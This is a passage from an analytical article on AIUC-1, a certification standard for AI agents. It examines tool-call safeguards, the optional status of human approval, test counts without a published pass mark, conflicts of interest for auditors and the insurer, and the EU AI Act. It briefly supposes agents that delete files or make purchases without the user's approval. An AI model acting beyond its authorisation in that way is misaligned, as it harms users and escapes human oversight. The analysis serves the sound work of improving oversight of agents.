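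AIUC can revise the standard every quarter. An update in early 2026 merged two requirements into others. *AIUC-1 Explained*, a guide from the AI security company Mindgard, reports that the January revision also introduced controls for voice agents. Two vendors certified in the same year may therefore have met different requirements, so a buyer needs to know which release each certificate covers.

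### Human approval is a "may"

Two of the reliability requirements concern tool calls. D003 requires safeguards to stop an agent's tool calls from "executing unauthorized actions", reaching restricted information or making decisions beyond their intended scope. D004 requires expert third parties to test for the same faults at least every three months. The table lists the controls under these two requirements and two others that relate to consent.

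| Requirement | Control | Level |
|---|---|---|
| D003, unsafe tool calls | Restrict the agent to approved functions and MCP servers, and check a call's parameters before it runs | Should |
| D003 | Limit the rate of calls and the size of transactions | Should |
| D003 | Record all tool calls and monitor them for violations | Should |
| D003 | Require human approval for sensitive operations | May |
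| D004, third-party tests | Test tool calls at least quarterly and document the results | Should |
| E015, activity logs | Record the full chain of an agent's actions, including human approvals | May |
| E016, disclosure | Tell users when an agent is acting autonomously | Should |

A vendor can therefore earn the certificate with an agent that deletes files without asking, as long as the vendor restricts and records the agent's calls and meets the other requirements. The standard is stricter about telling users that an agent acts on its own than about letting them approve its actions.

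Whether D004's tests would catch a missing approval depends on what "unauthorized" means. If a company has authorised its agent to delete files in a shared folder, a deletion there is within the agent's scope even if the user did not approve it. The testers would record a violation if the agent deleted files elsewhere, but they would have reason to record one inside the folder only if the company's policy required the user's approval.

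AIUC's submission shows how the evidence fits together, using the example of an agent that might issue an unauthorised refund. It lists human approval, "where selected as a supplemental control", as implementation evidence, alongside the settings for tools and transaction limits. The independent test evidence is an assessment that attempts unauthorised actions, access to restricted data and decisions outside the agent's scope. On this account, an auditor documents the approval step, but D004 does not require testers to deny approval and check whether the agent acts anyway.

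The logging rules make it harder to check later whether a person approved a tool call. A vendor has to record tool calls, but a log that links each call to a person's approval is supplemental. Without that link, an investigator may have little more information than an MCP server has. AIUC seems to recognise the value of the fuller record. It advised the FSB that auditable records of agents should include "human approvals, overrides, and exceptions", and that such records are better evidence than a model's account of its own reasoning.

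AIUC could close much of this gap with a small revision. It could require human approval for agents that make payments, delete data or send messages, and add a refusal test, like the one suggested for MCP's suite, to the quarterly tests.

### Thousands of tests and no published pass mark

According to Limebear, ElevenLabs' agents went through 5,835 technical tests in 14 risk categories. Fieldguide (2026), which makes AI software for auditors, describes the process as "thousands of adversarial scenarios derived from real-world incidents". The wiki page *AIUC-1* quotes an announcement by UiPath, an automation company, of "more than 2,000 enterprise risk scenarios". These are large numbers for agent testing, but the July text doesn't set a minimum number of scenarios, a number of repeats for each one or a pass mark, and AIUC doesn't appear to have published any.

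All three affect what the total means. ElevenLabs' categories average 417 tests each. If those tests were all independent and the agent passed every one, they would rule out a failure rate above about 0.7% on tests of that kind. If the total came from 100 scenarios repeated 58 times each, the evidence about new situations would be much weaker. Since the tests are attacks, they also don't measure how often an agent in ordinary use fails to ask when it should. An agent could resist every attack and still delete a draft without asking, because its developer never told it to ask.

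Vendors and AIUC describe a pass differently. Limebear writes that the standard produces "quantified pass/fail rates" for each category, which implies that an agent can fail some tests and still pass. The notes to *AIUC-1*, a podcast episode with AIUC's co-founder Rajiv Dattani, are stricter: "you either pass thousands of adversarial scans or you don't". Taken literally, that rule would be very hard for a nondeterministic system to meet. An agent that fails one test in 10,000 on average would have a 44% chance of failing at least one of 5,835 tests, and an agent that fails one in 1,000 would almost certainly fail at least one.

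A certificate therefore probably allows some failures, or else vendors fix the failures and testers retest the agent. Retesting is sensible but can mislead if it covers only the failed scenarios. Suppose an agent has a random 1% chance of failing each test. It would fail about 58 of 5,835 tests. If the vendor changed nothing and testers reran those 58 scenarios once each, the agent would have a 56% chance of passing them all. A retest needs many runs of each failed scenario, as well as new scenarios.

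AIUC's advice to the FSB is stricter on this point than its published standard. AIUC recommends that the evidence for a high-risk system include test methods, conditions, "acceptance criteria, limitations, and results". The public knows only that the agent passed, but a buyer can reasonably ask to see these details in the audit report, which is 100 pages long according to the podcast's notes.

### Who audits and who accredits

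An accredited audit firm assesses the vendor's controls, while AIUC tests the agent, reviews the assessment materials and issues the certificate. The audit firm can examine AIUC's test results. The audit firms include Schellman, the first to join, and the British standards body BSI. BSI's *AIUC Agentic AI Certification* describes BSI's part as an audit of "governance, policies, processes and operational controls".

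AIUC also accredits the auditors. Sensiba, an accounting firm, has provisional accreditation while it completes a witness audit, in which an observer checks how the firm carries out a real assessment. Witness audits are a normal way to vet auditors, but it is unusual for the owner of the standard to do the vetting. Certification bodies for ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard on managing AI, usually answer to a national accreditation body that neither wrote the standard nor sells certificates.

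In October 2026, AIUC partnered with the American Institute of CPAs (AICPA), the US accountants' professional body (Bramwell, 2026, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*). The partners call their offering the first comprehensive, independent review of business risk from AI systems and agents. The Professions Cloud's *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)* (2026) describes the offering as combining AIUC-1 with SOC 2, the AICPA's widely used form of report on how a company protects its customers' data.

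The partnership should make the certificate easier to sell, since many software buyers already ask for a SOC 2 report. It may also make the audits more disciplined, because accountants who do this work are subject to professional rules and peer review. But combining the two reviews wouldn't by itself separate the company that writes AIUC-1 from the company that tests agents against it.

### Zeltser's objections and AIUC's reply

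Cybersecurity executive Lenny Zeltser points out in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* that AIUC-1 doesn't define "AI agent". The vendor decides what counts as one, which of its agents to certify, and which tools and data the certificate covers. A company could certify a cautious customer-service agent and advertise the certificate beside a much riskier agent. AIUC proposed a definition of an agent to the FSB, but the July text of its own standard has none.

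The vendor also chooses and pays its auditor, so an auditor who is too thorough may lose the client. Zeltser warns that audit firms compete for repeat business, and that promises of "fast and easy" reports have already threatened the credibility of SOC 2.

Zeltser's most serious objection is that AIUC writes the standard, runs the tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance that a certificate makes available. He compares this with credit-rating agencies, which were paid by the companies they rated and whose inflated ratings contributed to the 2008 financial crisis. Schellman's *What is AIUC-1?* (2026) strengthens the comparison by reporting that AIUC's team helps the vendor find and fix gaps in its safeguards before the tests. AIUC therefore both advises and assesses vendors, while Schellman promises only to assess them.

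AIUC's founders reply that insurance gives them a reason to be strict. If a certified agent causes losses, the claims fall on AIUC, so a lenient test would cost it money. Underwriters Laboratories is a good precedent. American fire insurers backed its founders in the 1890s because they wanted to know which electrical equipment would burn buildings down, and its safety mark became one of the best known in the world.

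The reply is stronger the more of the loss AIUC bears. Suppose that passing a doubtful agent would earn AIUC $50,000 in fees and add $200,000 to expected claims. If AIUC paid every claim, it would expect to lose $150,000 by passing the agent. If it paid a tenth, it would expect to gain $30,000, at least until the insurers noticed. The notes to the *AIUC-1* podcast mention insurance "through Lloyd's of London", a market in which many separate insurers cover risks, but don't give AIUC's share of the losses. If outside insurers pay most of the claims, they have a stronger reason than AIUC to insist on strict tests. They can put pressure on AIUC by refusing to keep covering certified agents that prove expensive, but only after the losses have occurred.

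Insurance also gives testers more reason to look for some failures than others, because insurers care about losses that their policies cover. If an agent deletes the only copy of a user's thesis, the user may have no claim under the vendor's policy. An unapproved purchase that the shop refunds may cost too little for anyone to file a claim. Both actions would violate a consent rule, but the tester would have little financial reason to check for either.

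AIUC, which discloses its commercial interest, told the FSB that relying on a few assurance providers or testing methods could become "a source of correlated false confidence". This concern applies to AIUC-1 because one company runs the behavioural tests for every certificate.

### What public bodies are doing

No public body yet runs a comparable scheme for agents in general. In February 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative, which supports industry-led standards, open-source protocols, and research on agent security and identity. The initiative doesn't itself set requirements, and NIST doesn't issue certificates under it. Its results could still help certifiers, because a common way of identifying agents would make it easier to specify which agent a certificate covers.

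The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN's digital technology agency, announced a focus group on AI agents in July. *UN's digital agency launches an initiative to make AI agents trustworthy* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the group aims to keep agents identifiable and under human control. ITU focus groups can't adopt standards; they prepare material for the committees that write them. Countries are free to ignore the resulting standards.

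The EU's AI Act imposes legal duties on particular uses of AI, not on agents as such. A provider of a "high-risk" system, such as one that screens job applicants or assesses credit, must complete a conformity assessment before selling it. An agent that tidies folders isn't high-risk merely because it acts by itself. The duties were due to begin on 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus amendments, which the European Commission proposed in November 2025, move the date to 2 December 2027 for the uses the Act lists and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as lifts and toys.

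For most of the listed uses, the provider assesses its own system and documents, signs a declaration and adds the CE mark. Some biometric systems need an outside assessor, called a notified body. Providers who break these rules can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, a much heavier sanction than losing a voluntary certificate.

The Act also accounts for variation by requiring providers to test high-risk systems against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" suited to the systems' purpose, so a provider must set its pass mark before seeing the results. The Act leaves the numbers to providers and technical standards. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC have been writing those standards, and delays in their work were a main reason for the postponement. Once the EU formally recognises a standard, a provider that follows it gets a presumption of conformity,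 as under the European Accessibility Act.

The Act requires that people be able to oversee, override and stop a high-risk system, but that doesn't amount to approval before each action. The rule for remote biometric identification systems comes much closer. With some exceptions, nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. The rule specifies the action, the number of people and the order of events, so an investigator with complete records could find a violation. Legislators can evidently write a testable approval rule when they think the harm is serious enough.

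### Certificates for agents, companies and people

An AIUC-1 certificate covers an identified agentic system, while an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers a company's management system for AI, meaning its policies, responsibilities and procedures. The ISO/IEC 42001 certificate normally lasts three years, with annual checks. A company could follow an excellent procedure for deciding whether its agent should ask before deleting files, decide that it shouldn't, and keep that certificate. Schellman presents the two certificates as complementary because ISO/IEC 42001 covers how a company governs AI and AIUC-1 covers how it runs a particular agent.

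Other certificates cover people, such as the MCPA from the Agentic AI Foundation, which hosts MCP. Earning it shows knowledge of the subject, which may help an employer choose whom to hire, but someone who knows every consent clause in MCP could still build a host with no approval step. Because the names are similar, a vendor can easily list all three certificates on one web page, and a buyer can easily mistake a certified team or company for a certified agent.

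Even a product certificate may cover a platform rather than the agent a customer builds on it. ElevenLabs sells a platform on which other companies build voice agents, and Limebear says that these customers start with up to 75% of the certification requirements already met. Immobiliare.it, an Italian property site, certified its own agent in four weeks, with less than two hours of engineering work to configure the tests. The remaining requirements matter because the customer chooses the agent's instructions, tools and permissions. AIUC has argued to the FSB that a provider's certificates "do not by themselves demonstrate" that a particular use is properly configured and controlled. Similarly, an MCP library's score does not by itself demonstrate this for an application built on the library.

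### When the model, prompt or tools change

An AIUC-1 certificate lasts 12 months. *AIUC-1 Certification*, a guide from Fin, which makes a customer-service agent, says the vendor must undergo technical tests at least every three months to keep the certificate valid. Testing this often is much better than testing once a year, but an agent can change completely between tests.

AIUC-1 relies mainly on the vendor's own procedures to manage changes to an agent. Under requirement E004, the vendor must define which changes need formal approval and name someone accountable for each. These changes should include the choice of model, material changes to the main prompt, and the addition or removal of guardrails. Another requirement is that the vendor test such changes internally before release. The July text does not require the vendor to tell AIUC about a change or to wait for a new external test.

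Suppose testers finish on 1 March and the vendor switches to a new model the next day. The next external test could come as late as 1 June. If the agent makes 1,000 sensitive calls a day and the new model raises its violation rate from 0.1% to 1%, users would experience about 910 violations before that test instead of 91, and the certificate would remain valid the whole time.

E004 gives a 10% change in an agent's test performance as an example of a change that needs approval. That threshold is reasonable for overall quality but far too coarse for consent. An agent that went from asking for consent 99% of the time to 90% would stay under the threshold, yet it would fail to ask ten times as often. The threshold matters most when a provider updates its model without any decision by the vendor, because a shift in test results may then be the vendor's only warning.

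In its recommendations to the FSB, AIUC proposes a stronger approach, in which reassessment should follow changes such as a new model version, prompt, tool, permission or approval threshold, or any change to human oversight. The institution can limit the reassessment to the affected parts if it can show that the rest is unchanged. Under this approach, a new model would require a fresh estimate of the consent rule's violation rate if the model decides when to ask for consent, but only a quick check if the host's code decides.

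The AI Act goes further for high-risk systems and requires a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification". If a system keeps learning, changes that the provider planned and assessed in advance don't count as substantial modifications. The provider will often be the one to judge whether a modification is substantial.

Until AIUC-1 has a similar rule, buyers have to ask for the details of an audit. Zeltser advises them to ask which agent, tools, model versions and data flows it covered, and to request the results of the latest quarterly test. A certificate could include much of this information by listing the configuration tested, the release of the standard, the date of the last test and any changes since.

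### Four kinds of evidence compared

Agent certification is the only one of the four regimes below that routinely tests a finished agent with its model running, and the only one whose results have a fixed expiry date. Its test methods are also the least open to outsiders. Anyone can download the browser and MCP suites, run them and dispute a result, while a buyer who doubts an AIUC-1 result has to rely on the audit report.

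| | Browser suites | Accessibility reports | Protocol suites | Agent certificates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object tested | A version of a browser | A website or product | Usually a software library | An agentic system that the vendor selects |
| Tester | Browser makers, or anyone who runs the public tests | The vendor, or an evaluator it hires | The library's maintainers, whose evidence a working group reviews | AIUC tests behaviour; an accredited firm audits controls |
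| Evidence | Public results for each test | A verdict on each criterion, from software and human judgement | Scripted exchanges of messages | Policies, settings, logs and the results of simulated attacks |
| Treatment of variation | Repeated runs to find flaky tests; a separate result for optional features | Samples of pages; sometimes more than one evaluator | No language model in the test; any scored failure lowers the result | Thousands of tests, with no published rule on repeats or pass marks |
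| Expiry | None, but a result covers one version | Usually none, though any change can make a report obsolete | None, but a library can lose its tier if a test keeps failing | 12 months, with new tests at least every three |
| Sanction | Public embarrassment and broken sites | Lost contracts, lawsuits, and penalties for false claims | A lower tier | Loss of the certificate, and possibly of insurance |
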